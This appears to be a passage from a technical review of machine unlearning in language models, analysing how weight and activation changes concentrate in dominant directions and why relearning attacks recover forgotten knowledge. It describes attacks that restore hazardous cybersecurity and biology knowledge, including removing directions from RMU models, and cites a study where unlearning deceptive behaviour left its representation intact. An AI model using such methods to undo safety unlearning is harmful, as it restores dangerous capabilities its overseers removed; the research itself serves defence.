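Exact rank counts a singular value of 0.001 as much as one of 1,000, so it is of little use here. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an effective rank, which counts only singular values that differ significantly from zero. Its method keeps only the largest singular values.

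The rank of a weight change does not determine whether a layer's outputs change mostly along the directions in which they already vary most. Shrinking every entry of a weight matrix by 10% is a full-rank change, but it changes the outputs most along those directions. A rank-one change moves the outputs along a single direction, which may be one along which they normally hardly vary.

### How shared directions accumulate in a gradient

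The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over tokens of outer products, $G = \sum_t g_t a_t^\top$, where $a_t$ is the input activation at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient arriving at the layer's output. Write each vector as an average plus a private remainder, $a_t = \mu + s_t$ and $g_t = \gamma + e_t$. The remainders sum to zero, so for $N$ tokens

$$G = N\,\gamma\mu^\top + \sum_t e_t s_t^\top$$

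The first term has rank one, and its length grows with $N$. If the private parts are unrelated to one another, they partly cancel, so the second term's length grows only with $\sqrt N$.

If the two averages have length 1 and the private parts have length 3, the shared term makes up only 1% of the squared length of a typical token's outer product. It makes up about 55% in the sum over 100 tokens and about 99% in the sum over 10,000. The mean activation can therefore have a large effect on the update even if it is a small part of every activation. The output gradients must also share a direction, because the shared term vanishes if $\gamma$ is zero.

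The second term also favours some directions. If the private gradients are unrelated to the private activations, the term's expected squared length along an input direction is proportional to the variance of the activations in that direction. If two directions have variances of 100 and 1, the weight change is ten times as long along the first. A token's activation is typically ten times as large along that direction too, so the effect on the layer's output is 100 times as large. Activation size counts twice here, as it did when a strongly active but unrelated neuron accounted for most of the drop in a logit.

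Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) found in *RepSelect* that the 50 largest directions of the accumulated forget-set gradient overlapped by 65% with the 50 directions in which the activations varied most. The activations therefore explain much of the gradient's structure, but not all of it. An optimizer that equalises singular values, like the spectral updates of Choi and colleagues, would weaken the link between this structure and the final weight change.

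### The change ratio and the recovery ratio

Xiao and colleagues measured the third matrix, the activation change, by recording the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B at every token of a forget set about cybersecurity. For each layer, they subtracted the mean and applied principal component analysis, which finds orthogonal directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in order of decreasing variance $\sigma_1^2 \ge \sigma_2^2 \ge \dots$. The first few (dominant) components held most of the variance, and the remaining (minor) components formed a long tail.

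Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be a token's activations in the original model, after unlearning and after a relearning attack. For each component they computed

$$\text{change}_k = \frac{|\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j |\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_j\rangle|}, \qquad \text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}$$

The change ratio is a component's share of the total movement during unlearning. The recovery ratio is the fraction of the component's own movement that relearning reversed. For example, suppose the dominant of two components goes from 10 to 4 during unlearning and back to 9.4 after relearning, while the minor one goes from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.55. The dominant component has a change ratio of 92% and a recovery ratio of 90%, while the minor one has a change ratio of 8% and a recovery ratio of 10%.

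After gradient ascent (GA), the dominant components accounted for most of the movement. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the movement in these components, but much less in the minor ones. The same pattern appeared with NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, a loss that pushes feed-forward outputs to be orthogonal to their original values. The pattern changed little as the forget set varied from a quarter of the data to all of it.

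They also repeated the experiment with LoRA, which caps the rank of each weight change at a chosen value. The pattern was the same at ranks from 8 to 64 as with unrestricted training, so the activation changes were concentrated with or without a limit on rank.

The change ratio does not show that unlearning singles out the dominant components. In the invented case, the dominant component lost 60% of its value and the minor one lost 50%, which is nearly the same. If unlearning shrank every centred activation by 10%, the dominant components would still have the highest change ratios because they are larger. Dividing each change by the component's usual spread, or comparing the results with ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text, would separate selective change from this effect of scale.

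The recovery ratio does not have this problem, because it compares each component with itself. But it is less reliable for minor components, because it divides by the distance unlearning moved the component, which is small for them. If unlearning moved a component by 0.05, random movement of 0.02 during the attack changes the ratio by 0.4.

### Why the movement should follow the variance

Xiao and colleagues derive the first pattern by following the effect of one training step on other tokens. They assume that activations respond linearly to small weight changes:

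$$h_\theta(x) \approx h_o(x) + J(x)\,\Delta\theta$$

Here the Jacobian $J(x)$ contains the effect of each weight on the activations of token $x$. A step of size $\eta$ on that token changes the weights by $-\eta J(x)^\top g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is now the gradient of the forget loss with respect to the token's activations. The activations of any other token $x'$ then move by

$$\Delta h(x') = -\eta\, J(x')J(x)^\top g(x) = -\eta\, K(x',x)\, g(x)$$

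The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one token affects another. The next assumption is that $K$ is close to $\kappa I$, a constant times the identity matrix. Every token then moves by $-\eta\kappa\, g(x)$, and the average squared movement along component $k$ is

$$\eta^2\kappa^2\; v_k^\top\, \mathbb{E}[g g^\top]\, v_k$$

The remaining task is to show that the gradients vary along the same directions as the activations. For a squared loss that pulls activations towards a target $t$, the gradient is $h_o - t$. If the target is unrelated to the activations, the gradient has variance $\sigma_k^2$ along component $k$, plus a term from the target. For GA and NPO, Xiao and colleagues approximate the gradient as a linear function of the activations and argue that this function roughly preserves the dominant components. Adding up $T$ independent steps gives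 their first theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle^2 \;\propto\; T\sigma_k^2 + \text{a small remainder}$$

If two components have variances of 100 and 1, their squared movements differ by a factor of 100 and their movements by a factor of 10. The change ratio uses the movements, so with only these two components it would be about 91% for the dominant one. Relative to its usual spread, however, each component moves by the same amount. The theorem therefore predicts the same pattern as uniform shrinking, with no special preference for dominant components.

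Adding up the steps in this way also leaves out a potentially large term, the movement due to the average gradient. Squared movement grows in proportion to $T$ only if the steps point in unrelated directions. Suppose that along some component the steps have an average of 1 and a random spread of 3. After 100 steps, the average has moved the activations by 100 and the random part by only about 30. The derivation treats the average gradient as a small correction, but over a long run it would determine where the activations end up. All forget examples share this average gradient, and the theorem does not require it to point along high-variance directions.

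### Why dominant components should recover first

The second theorem concerns the attack. After $T_r$ relearning steps,

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T_r}$$

where $c$ is a constant that includes the learning rate. Each step closes a fraction $c\sigma_k^2$ of the remaining gap, so the gap shrinks exponentially.

| Variance of the component | $cT_r = 0.05$ | $cT_r = 0.5$ | $cT_r = 5$ |
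|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 39% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 5% | 39% | 99% |

With $cT_r = 0.05$, the attack reverses nearly all the movement along the first component and almost none along the last. Under this formula, minor components only take longer to recover, so an attacker who trains 100 times as long recovers them too.

A single linear layer shows why variance should affect the speed of recovery. Let unlearning change the layer's weights by $D$, and let the attacker restore its original outputs by minimising the average of $\frac12\|Da\|^2$ over inputs $a$. The gradient is $D\,\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$. Along an input direction whose mean squared activation is $\alpha$, each gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining change by $1-\eta\alpha$. Recovery is therefore fast along directions where the attacker's data has large activations. The mean activation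 also contributes to $\alpha$, because the activations are not centred.

Xiao and colleagues give a similar calculation for cross-entropy, in which the decay rate is the product $\alpha_i\beta_j$. Here $\alpha_i$ is the mean squared activation along direction $i$, and $\beta_j$ is the mean squared output gradient along direction $j$. A change decays 100 times as fast when both factors are 10 as when both are 1.

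This calculation supports the second theorem better than the main proof does. If the attacker pulled activations directly back to their original values, a kernel of $\kappa I$ would close every gap at the same rate, whatever its variance. Any difference in speed must come from the curvature of the attacker's loss, but the main proof's rate is based on the size of the gradients. For cross-entropy, curvature and gradient size match when the labels follow the model's own predictions. An unlearned model gives the forget-set text a low probability, so the two may not match at the start of an attack.

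Xiao and colleagues also argue that even a long attack cannot rebuild the minor components. Let $\rho$ be the share of a component's variance that examples on the same topic have in common. In a batch of $B$ examples, the signal-to-noise ratio of the relearning gradient is about $\sqrt{B\rho/(1-\rho)}$. For $B=32$, this is 17 at $\rho=0.9$ and 0.57 at $\rho=0.01$. But averaging over 100 independent batches would raise the ratio at $\rho=0.01$ to 5.7, so the argument rules out recovery only if $\rho$ is practically zero.

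### Which assumptions have evidence

The two theorems rest on five assumptions, and measurements directly support only the first.

| Assumption | Support |
|---|---|
| A few components hold most of the activation variance | Measured, for four sizes of forget set |
| Activations respond linearly to weight changes | Argued from the small size of unlearning updates |
| The kernel is close to a constant times the identity | Argued; exact only for infinitely wide networks |
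| For GA and NPO, gradients follow the activation spectrum | Argued from the model's low loss on the forget set |
| The attacker's data vary along the same directions | Assumed as part of the threat |

For a linear layer with output $z = Wa$, a step on the layer's weights for a token with input $a$ moves the output of a token with input $a'$ by $-\eta\,(a\cdot a')\,g$. These weights therefore contribute a multiple of the identity to the kernel, and the multiple depends on how similar the two tokens' inputs are. In the earlier example, with a shared part of length 1 and private parts of length 3, a step moves the training token's output ten times as far as that of a typical other token. If the kernel were constant, a step would move the outputs of retain-set tokens as far as those of forget-set tokens, and selective unlearning would be impossible. Weights in earlier layers add terms that need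 not be multiples of the identity.

The assumption about GA and NPO is the weakest. These losses depend on activations only through the logits, so their gradients point only along activation directions that later layers use to compute the logits. Suppose an activation has two components with variances of 100 and 1, and the forget-set logit equals the second component. The dominant component then has no effect on the loss, so the gradient of GA points entirely along the minor one. The model in this example can still fit its data well using the minor component, contrary to Xiao and colleagues' argument that a well-trained model's later layers must be aligned with the dominant components to have reached a low loss.

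They also cite the concentration they measured under GA and NPO as confirmation of this assumption. The measurement is reasonable evidence that something in these models produces the pattern, but it cannot independently support a theorem meant to explain the same pattern.

### Does depth create a low-rank bias?

Theories of low-rank bias in deep networks suggest another reason to expect concentrated updates. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, studied a linear network whose output is a product of matrices, $W = W_N\cdots W_1$. They proved that each singular value $\sigma$ of the product evolves as

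$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = N\,\sigma^{2-2/N}\,p$$

where $p$ is the strength with which the loss pulls along that singular direction. With one layer, the speed does not depend on $\sigma$. With two it is proportional to $\sigma$, and with three to $\sigma^{4/3}$, so large singular values grow faster and small ones lag behind. In their experiments, the group completed 100-by-100 matrices of low rank from a sample of the entries. When few entries were available, networks with three or four layers recovered the missing ones much better than networks with two.

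This bias depends strongly on starting near zero. The table compares two singular directions with constant pulls of 2 and 1. In the middle column, both singular values start at 0.001, and training stops when the first reaches 1. In the last column, both start at 10, and training stops when the first has risen by 1.

| Layers | Second singular value, start at 0.001 | Rise in the second, start at 10 |
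|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.48 |

Depth leaves the second direction almost unused when training starts near zero, but it makes almost no difference when the starting value is large. In that case, the change along each direction follows the pull along that direction. Fine-tuning a trained model is closer to this case.

Depth can still matter if the starting values differ. In a two-layer network with singular values of 10 and 1 and equal pulls from the loss, a small step changes the first ten times as much, so when the loss pulls both down, they shrink by the same proportion. The dominant direction again changes more, but only because its singular value started larger. The formula also requires the layers to be balanced, which for single weights means equal size, as in the two-weight model that started at $a = b = 2$. Trained transformers may not be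 balanced, and they are not linear.

A small change in the weights does not imply a low-rank one either. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give a matrix completion problem in which training has to fill in one unknown entry $w$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} w & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

At $w=0$ both singular values are 1. At $w=10$ they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is much larger but much closer to rank one. Standard norms, such as the sum of the singular values, are smallest at $w=0$. Razin and Cohen prove that gradient flow on a product of two or more matrices, from a small random start, sends $w$ towards infinity with probability at least one half. Every norm of the matrix then grows while its effective rank falls. The preference for nearby solutions is therefore separate from the preference for low rank, so evidence for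 one is not evidence for the other.

This theory also can't be combined with the analysis by Xiao and colleagues. *Adaptive and Implicit Regularization for Matrix Completion* (2022) notes that deep factorizations have a low-rank bias only when training is nonlinear. They have no such bias when they start in the linearised regime, where the neural tangent kernel describes training. Both theorems about dominant components assume the linearised regime. If that assumption holds, the concentration comes from the data and the loss, and depth does not add to it.

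### Measurements of the weight change

No published study appears to report the rank or the full set of singular values of the weight changes that unlearning produces in a language model. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) cites the assumption that adapting a language model changes its weights in a low-rank way. It uses LoRA for unlearning, so the low rank of its updates is part of the design rather than a finding.

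The nearest direct measurement comes from Sondej and colleagues, who projected weight updates onto the principal components of the activations entering feed-forward matrices. For hazardous biology in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, 33% to 41% of the update's norm fell in the top 50 components across four standard unlearning methods. The figure was 34% for a simulated attacker who fine-tuned on forget-set text for 50 steps. These percentages are relative to the part of the update within a larger group of leading components, so they are upper bounds on the top 50's share of the whole update. A disproportionate share of the update lies along shared directions, but at least half of its norm appears to lie elsewhere.

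Two updates can lie in the same 50 dimensions and still point in unrelated directions. To reverse unlearning, the attack has to move the weights back along the line that unlearning moved them. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tested this for each neuron by splitting the movement during later fine-tuning into components parallel and perpendicular to the original erasure. Even fine-tuning on unrelated data consistently moved the weights parallel to the erasure, which random drift would not explain.

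In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) applied singular value decomposition to the weight changes of three published models. One had unlearned the Harry Potter books, one had unlearned hazardous knowledge through RMU, and one had been trained to divert harmful requests. They took the 20 largest output directions from each of two matrices per layer and flagged an input when a token's activations aligned unusually strongly with one of them. This detected 36% to 95% of inputs on forgotten topics, depending on the model, with few false alarms. Removing such directions from the activations also restored some of the RMU model's hazardous knowledge. The largest directions clearly affect the unlearned behaviour, but detection could succeed even if they made up only a small part of the weight change.

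An update's size and rank also need to be measured separately. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) measured the size of LoRA updates in vision-language models and found that layers 24 to 31 changed disproportionately. This is some of the best evidence that unlearning changes the weights most at the output end of a network. But a large update can have any rank up to the adapter's limit, and updates limited to rank 8 don't show what unrestricted training would have done.

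### Dominant components and blocking at the output

Moving dominant components differs from blocking the output. A dominant component is a direction along which forget-set activations vary widely, and every layer has its own. Xiao and colleagues average their change ratios over all 32 layers, so the ratios don't show whether the movement began in early or late layers. Lowering a token's row in the unembedding matrix blocks an answer without changing any feed-forward activation. The single-bias edit that suppressed a whole image class was pure blocking of this kind, and it would have no change ratio because every activation stayed the same.

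The connection to suppression depends on what the dominant components represent. Sondej and colleagues translated components into vocabulary by passing them through the unembedding matrix. On the biology forget set, the dominant components corresponded to broad topic words such as "virus" and common words such as "the", while minor ones responded to narrow technical passages. If this holds generally, unlearning could change how a model handles an entire topic while leaving most of the facts stored, and the later layers would then fail to produce them.

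The evidence that dominant components are shared with other text is mixed. Sondej and colleagues report that the top 50 components held 36% of the variance of the retain-set activations. Changing them is therefore likely to cause collateral damage. But they also found that forget-set variance was about four times retain-set variance in the top components, and only 1.3 to 1.4 times in the bottom ones. By that measure, the dominant components are more specific to the forget set than the bottom ones are.

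The steering result in the multilingual study more strongly supports a shared form of suppression. The average shift that brought back many of the lost answers was the same for every question, so it had rank one. But nobody showed that the shift lay along the dominant components.

Xiao and colleagues tried an attack that trained the unlearned model's feed-forward activations to match the original's on one part of the forget set. On a model unlearned with GA, the attack raised accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions from 25.2% to 58.6%, slightly above the original model's 57.6%. They conclude that GA had left the internal representations essentially intact. The facts must have survived, but the attack itself changes the activations, so it could have succeeded even if GA had already changed them substantially. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered almost as much accuracy, reaching 57.0%.

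One of their comparisons suggests that concentration isn't the whole explanation. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) removes the dominant components from gradients before each update. Adding it to MLP Breaking lowered accuracy after relearning from 55.8% to 37.2% on the cybersecurity questions, but the activation changes were still concentrated in the dominant components. Two models can therefore have similar change ratios but differ greatly in how well they resist relearning. This may be because CIR filters each layer's weight updates, while the change ratio also includes changes passed on from earlier layers.

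Experiments that intervene on the updates are more informative about cause. Sondej and colleagues restricted unlearning to one band of gradient components at a time. Unlearning in low-variance bands generally suppressed more before the attack, and the attack recovered less. Xiao and colleagues' Minor Component Unlearning exploits the same difference. On harmful text about animals in Qwen3.5-9B, however, unlearning in high-variance bands suppressed more at first and then lost more of the effect. Only that exception fits the simple account that updates along shared directions lower the forget loss fastest and are easiest to reverse. In the other cases, unlearning in high-variance bands seems to have reached the limit on damage to ordinary text before it had suppressed much.

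## Simplicity bias and what happens after the forget loss is satisfied

When unlearning acts on what all the forget examples share, the model in effect learns one general rule, such as not answering questions about a topic. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, so the model may learn to block answers first because that is simpler than removing the knowledge behind them. Research on this tendency also bears on premise 4, because a network often stops learning once a simple rule has made its loss small.

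### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient-trained networks to use the simplest feature that is sufficient for the task. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) count a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces to classify as well as the feature allows. They built datasets of 50 coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly. One cut separates the two classes along the first coordinate. The classes alternate in five bands along each of the others, so separating them takes four cuts.

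Shuffling a coordinate's values removes its information about the label, which makes it possible to test whether a trained network uses that coordinate. Shuffling the simple coordinate lowered the network's ranking score to 0.5, the level of random guessing. Shuffling all 49 complex coordinates left the score at 1.0, so the network had ignored them. The bias persisted when noise prevented the simple coordinate from predicting the label perfectly.

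Gradient starvation is a possible mechanism. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, point out that once a network classifies an example correctly with one feature, the cross-entropy gradient from that example shrinks, which leaves little signal for learning other features. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

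$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

They prove this for two coupled features of unequal strength, in binary classification and in the linearised regime. In one of their experiments, they moved two classes of points slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, and this made a network ignore the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam did not change this result. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, the 2018 paper that coined the term, describes starvation by frequency, in which features that occur in most examples slow the learning of rarer ones.

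Simplicity in this sense differs from low norm, low rank and shallow depth. Shah and colleagues observed straight boundaries that run close to the data, although a bent boundary that used all the features would have a larger margin. For linear classifiers, a large margin goes with a small norm, so the simplest solution need not have the smallest norm. A network that uses only one banded coordinate can have a first layer of rank one, but it still needs four cuts. The number of cuts also does not depend on which layer makes them.

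### In what sense blocking is simpler

Suppose the hidden state's component along some direction is large for questions on the forget topic and close to zero otherwise. A blocking rule then needs only one threshold on that component, while erasing 100 separately stored facts takes 100 edits. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, a rule made of one detecting vector and one output vector takes 8,192 numbers, and 100 edits of the same form take 819,200.

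However, removal can be simple too. If all the facts depend on the same few neurons, one change to those neurons could erase them all. Gradient descent also doesn't depend on how many cuts or numbers it takes to describe a solution, so a shorter description does not by itself make a solution easier to reach. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work had no general and rigorous definition of a feature, which is why the experiments on simplicity bias used artificial data. It is even less clear what should count as a feature in a language model's knowledge of a topic.

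Some evidence suggests that unlearned models use general rules. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* reports that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from key tokens in the prompt. Emphasising those tokens without changing the weights recovered about twice as much knowledge as sampling many answers at random. The steering result in the multilingual study also fits a general rule better than a separate edit for each fact.

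### One fact, many facts and overlapping topics

If blocking has an advantage because one rule covers many facts, the advantage should shrink for a single isolated fact. The earlier invented example can be extended to show this. Let $N$ facts each have a logit that must fall by 10. One shared blocking weight lowers every logit by $k$ per unit, and each fact has its own weight, whose erosion lowers that fact's logit by 1 per unit. All $N$ facts contribute to the gradient of the shared weight, so gradient descent moves it $kN$ units for every unit of erosion. Training stops when each fact has eroded by

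$$r = \frac{10}{1+k^2N}$$

Removal without any blocking would take $r = 10$.

| Case | Facts $N$ | Slope of blocking $k$ | Erosion of each fact $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| An isolated fact | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A whole topic | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A topic that overlaps with retained text | 100 | 0.1 | 5 |

Raising either $k$ or $N$ lowers $r$, so this is a case of starvation. The isolated fact is reduced by half the amount needed for full removal, while each of the 100 facts is reduced by 1% of that amount.

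In the last row, the blocking rule has to leave retained text alone, and only a tenth of its slope remains usable. Such a rule is also less simple, because hiding dangerous virology but keeping ordinary virology takes at least two conditions, one for the subject and one for the danger. In TOFU, where forgotten and retained questions have the same format, the rule must recognise the names of particular authors. The calculation assumes that overlap obstructs only blocking, but in a real model it probably obstructs erosion too.

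Tests of these predictions are weak. As in the two-weight model, an attack on a single fact cannot distinguish blocking from removal. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) took TOFU models that had unlearned 40 or 400 questions and fine-tuned them on 20 of those questions. Averaged over 14 methods, this attack raised the word overlap between the models' answers and the true ones to 0.49 for the small forget set and 0.41 for the large one. The prediction was a higher overlap for the large set, but the 20 questions were half of the small set and only 5% of the large one, and the models had forgotten less of the small set before the attack.

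*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) studied overlap in image classifiers. It found that accuracy on forgotten images fell further when the network's internal representations of the forget and retain sets were more similar, and concluded that unlearning had removed more information in those cases. This fits the last row of the table, although lower accuracy could also mean stronger suppression. *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (2026) found that images were hard to unlearn when a shortcut feature pointed to the right class and easy when it was misleading. Simple features that a network learns easily can therefore be hard to remove, which is a reason not to treat unlearning as learning in reverse.

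The formula contains only slopes and the number of facts that share a rule, so blocking a whole topic has an advantage even without a separate preference for simplicity. No unlearning experiment has yet separated this advantage from the effect of such a preference.

### Forget gradients at low probability

Premise 4 is that little pressure towards removal remains once the model blocks the output. Yin and colleagues define a class of losses whose forget gradient vanishes as the correct token's probability $p$ goes to zero. A loss is token-saturating if its gradient with respect to that token's logit is at most $\rho(p)$, where $\rho(p)$ goes to zero as $p$ does. The table shows this gradient for a one-token answer whose probability under the original model was 0.9. UNDIAL trains the model towards a lowered probability, which is 0.05 here.

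| Current probability | GA | NPO, $\beta=1$ | NPO, $\beta=0.1$ | UNDIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.67 | −0.05 |

NPO is token-saturating, but GA is not. At $\beta = 0.1$, NPO hardly saturates on a single token, but it saturates quickly on long answers because its gradient weight depends on the probability of the whole answer. If each of 50 tokens becomes ten times less likely, the weight falls to about 0.00002. UNDIAL's gradient vanishes at its target, and below the target it raises the token's probability again.

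Because all the words in an answer share this weight, making one word less likely also shrinks the gradient for the others. If the answer is "She was born in Kuwait in 1956" and $\beta = 1$, making "She" a thousand times less likely reduces the gradient for every word, including "Kuwait" and "1956", to about 0.2% of its GA size. The early gradient is also largest on words the model was unsure of, so NPO could satisfy its loss by suppressing the wording and leave the fact almost untouched.

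Little else would then weaken the stored fact. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a weight decay coefficient of 0.01, AdamW's weight decay shrinks a weight by about 0.01% over 1,000 steps. Gradients from the retain set could change the fact, but only incidentally.

Under GA, the gradient remains large, but it need not point towards removal. In the two-weight model $f = ab$, where $b$ stores the fact and $a$ expresses it, GA from $a = 1$, $b = 4$ first reaches $a = 0$, $b = 3.87$. If training continues, $a$ becomes negative. Since $a^2 - b^2$ stays at −15, the stored weight then grows:

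| Stage | $a$ | $b$ | Output $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Output blocked | 0 | 3.87 | 0 |
| Further GA | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| Further still | −4 | 5.57 | −22.3 |

The extra training restores and then strengthens the stored fact while the output moves further in the wrong direction. The same happens with NPO, but more slowly because its gradient shrinks.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports a similar reversal in two reasoning models that unlearned a behaviour. After unlearning, a classifier could still distinguish activations under two contrasting kinds of prompt with 93% to 99% accuracy, compared with 99% before, and the direction that separated them at layer 8 had barely changed. At layer 56, the average position along the original direction went from +176 to −171 in one model and from +210 to −126 in the other. If unlearning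 had removed the distinction, the layer 56 values should have moved towards zero.

A comparison of finished models also suggests that GA's persistent gradient has little benefit. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) found that GA made forgotten text harder to extract than NPO did, but hurt retention of other text more. When they mixed each unlearned model's weights with the original model's until retention was similar, NPO performed better overall.

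### The margin at which training stops

Yin and colleagues measured how far training had pushed the correct answer down. Their margin is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor, at the position in the answer where the model is least certain. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the retrained model's margin was −4.0, so the competitor was about 55 times as likely as the correct token. Fourteen unlearning methods produced margins between −2.3 and −0.1, where the competitor was at most ten times as likely. Across three model sizes, 41 of 42 unlearned models had higher margins than the retrained model. The exception was a badly damaged model trained with gradient difference. Models with higher margins tended to recover more after an attack.

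Many of these models had therefore not suppressed the answer as far as retraining would. Yin and colleagues attribute this to saturation, which lets the retain loss keep the margin from falling further. Saturation may contribute, but it cannot be the common cause, because gradient difference, RMU and UNDIAL stopped in the same range and are not token-saturating. For these three methods, the proof simply assumes that the retain loss keeps the correct token's odds above some level.

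Their remedy, margin calibration, adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the model's margin and the retrained model's, so its gradient does not fade just because the token has become improbable. A second penalty keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary instructions close to the retrained model's. They logged 200 steps of this training on a model already unlearned with a variant of NPO. The norm of the margin penalty's gradient started at 12.2 and stayed above 5.4 until the margin passed the retrained model's. With plain GA, the loss on retained text rose into the hundreds within about ten steps.

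Calibration lowered the average word overlap after a 20-example attack from 0.41 to 0.18, but general usefulness on TOFU fell sharply, from 0.27 to 0.11. The margins also far overshot the target, averaging about 31 below the retrained model's, a factor of more than a trillion in relative probability. Missing knowledge alone would not make the correct answer this unlikely.

The paper's own theory explains robustness in the same way. An attacker with a limited number of bounded steps can raise the margin by only a limited amount, so a model whose margin starts low enough will stay below the retrained model's margin. A low starting margin would make relearning harder even if all the knowledge were still present. Slow relearning can therefore result from very deep suppression, and a relearning attack alone cannot rule this out.

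Another version of the method casts doubt on whether the persistent gradient is what makes it robust. This version uses the original model's margins as the target, which leaves the forget penalty largely inactive, yet it was almost as robust. Its average overlap after the attack was 0.20, while usefulness fell to 0.07. Damage to the model may explain part of the improvement in both versions.

### Neurons that suppress the knowledge

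If blocking adds something new to a network, it should be possible to find the parts that do the blocking. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for what they call spurious unlearning neurons, which come to lower the probability of an answer while the neurons that carry the knowledge stay intact. They scored each neuron $i$, meaning each entry of the vectors inside attention and feed-forward blocks, by

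$$A_i = h_i \cdot \frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the correct answer. A positive score means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative score means that it opposes it. For each neuron, they took the highest and lowest scores over the tokens of a question and averaged each over the forget set. They then compared two changes caused by unlearning, the fall in positive scores, which they interpret as erasure, and the growth of negative scores, which they interpret as hiding.

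Negative scores generally grew more than positive scores fell. With gradient difference, positive scores fell only in the last layers. The new negative influence appeared mainly in the query and key parts of attention, which determine how much each token draws on the others. This agrees with the finding that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from important tokens.

However, the scores can change even when a neuron's contribution doesn't, because they depend on the answer's current probability $P$. If a neuron always contributes −1 to the correct token's logit, its score is $-P(1-P)$. This is about −0.01 when $P = 0.99$ and −0.25 when $P = 0.5$, so the neuron appears to become about 25 times as suppressive. Supporting neurons would seem to grow in the same way, but the method counts any growth in positive scores as zero. Yang and colleagues found that positive scores rose after gradient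 difference. They interpret this as competition between neurons, but the change in $P$ could also produce it. If the original model was less sure of its answer, the distortion could go the other way.

A separate test avoids this problem by decoding each layer's hidden states with the model's word embeddings and checking whether the correct answer is more probable than a random wrong one. A model with no knowledge of the answer should rank the correct one higher half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, the rate in layers 18 to 27 was about 20%, so the hidden states still contained enough information about the correct answer to rank it systematically lower.

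### A regulariser against new suppression

To prevent such neurons from forming, Yang and colleagues added a penalty to gradient difference, a method they call SSIUU. At each step, it selects the parameters with negative scores and penalises the squared change in those scores since the previous step:

$$L = L_{\text{GD}} + \lambda \sum_{i:\,A_i<0} \left(A_i^{\,t} - A_i^{\,t-1}\right)^2$$

Each score here is a parameter multiplied by its gradient, which is faster to compute than a score based on activations. The penalty applies when training strengthens parameters that oppose the answer, but not when it weakens parameters that support it.

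They tested the method on FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about celebrities, of which the models had to forget 5%. In one attack, they retrained the models on 10% or 30% of the forgotten questions and tested them on the rest. In another, they retrained the models on 1,000 unrelated instructions from the Alpaca dataset. All the models scored zero before the attacks because the test included only questions they had answered wrongly. The table shows the highest accuracy reached during retraining, averaged over three runs.

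| Method | Llama, 10% | Llama, 30% | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, 10% | Qwen, 30% | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 68% | 73% | 17% | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 55% | 33% | 28% | 43% | 23% |
| RMU | 53% | 76% | 14% | 42% | 47% | 24% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 19% | 23% | 48% | 18% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 14% | 13% | 5% | 29% | 13% |

SSIUU had the lowest score in every column, and it kept more accuracy on other questions than plain gradient difference. But the questions have three options, so a model that forgot everything and only changed its guesses could score up to about 33%. Only scores well above this level are evidence that knowledge returned. By that standard, NPO also passed on Llama, and its gap from SSIUU in the first column is about one question.

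The results on TOFU were more modest. After retraining on 30% of the forgotten questions, SSIUU regained about 27% of the word overlap it had lost, compared with 46% for plain gradient difference. The two methods performed equally against the Alpaca attack. There was no retrained model for comparison, so some of the 27% may be new learning. The penalty also needs tuning. A $\lambda$ of 0.0001 left the FaithUn model vulnerable, and 0.01 began to damage its other knowledge.

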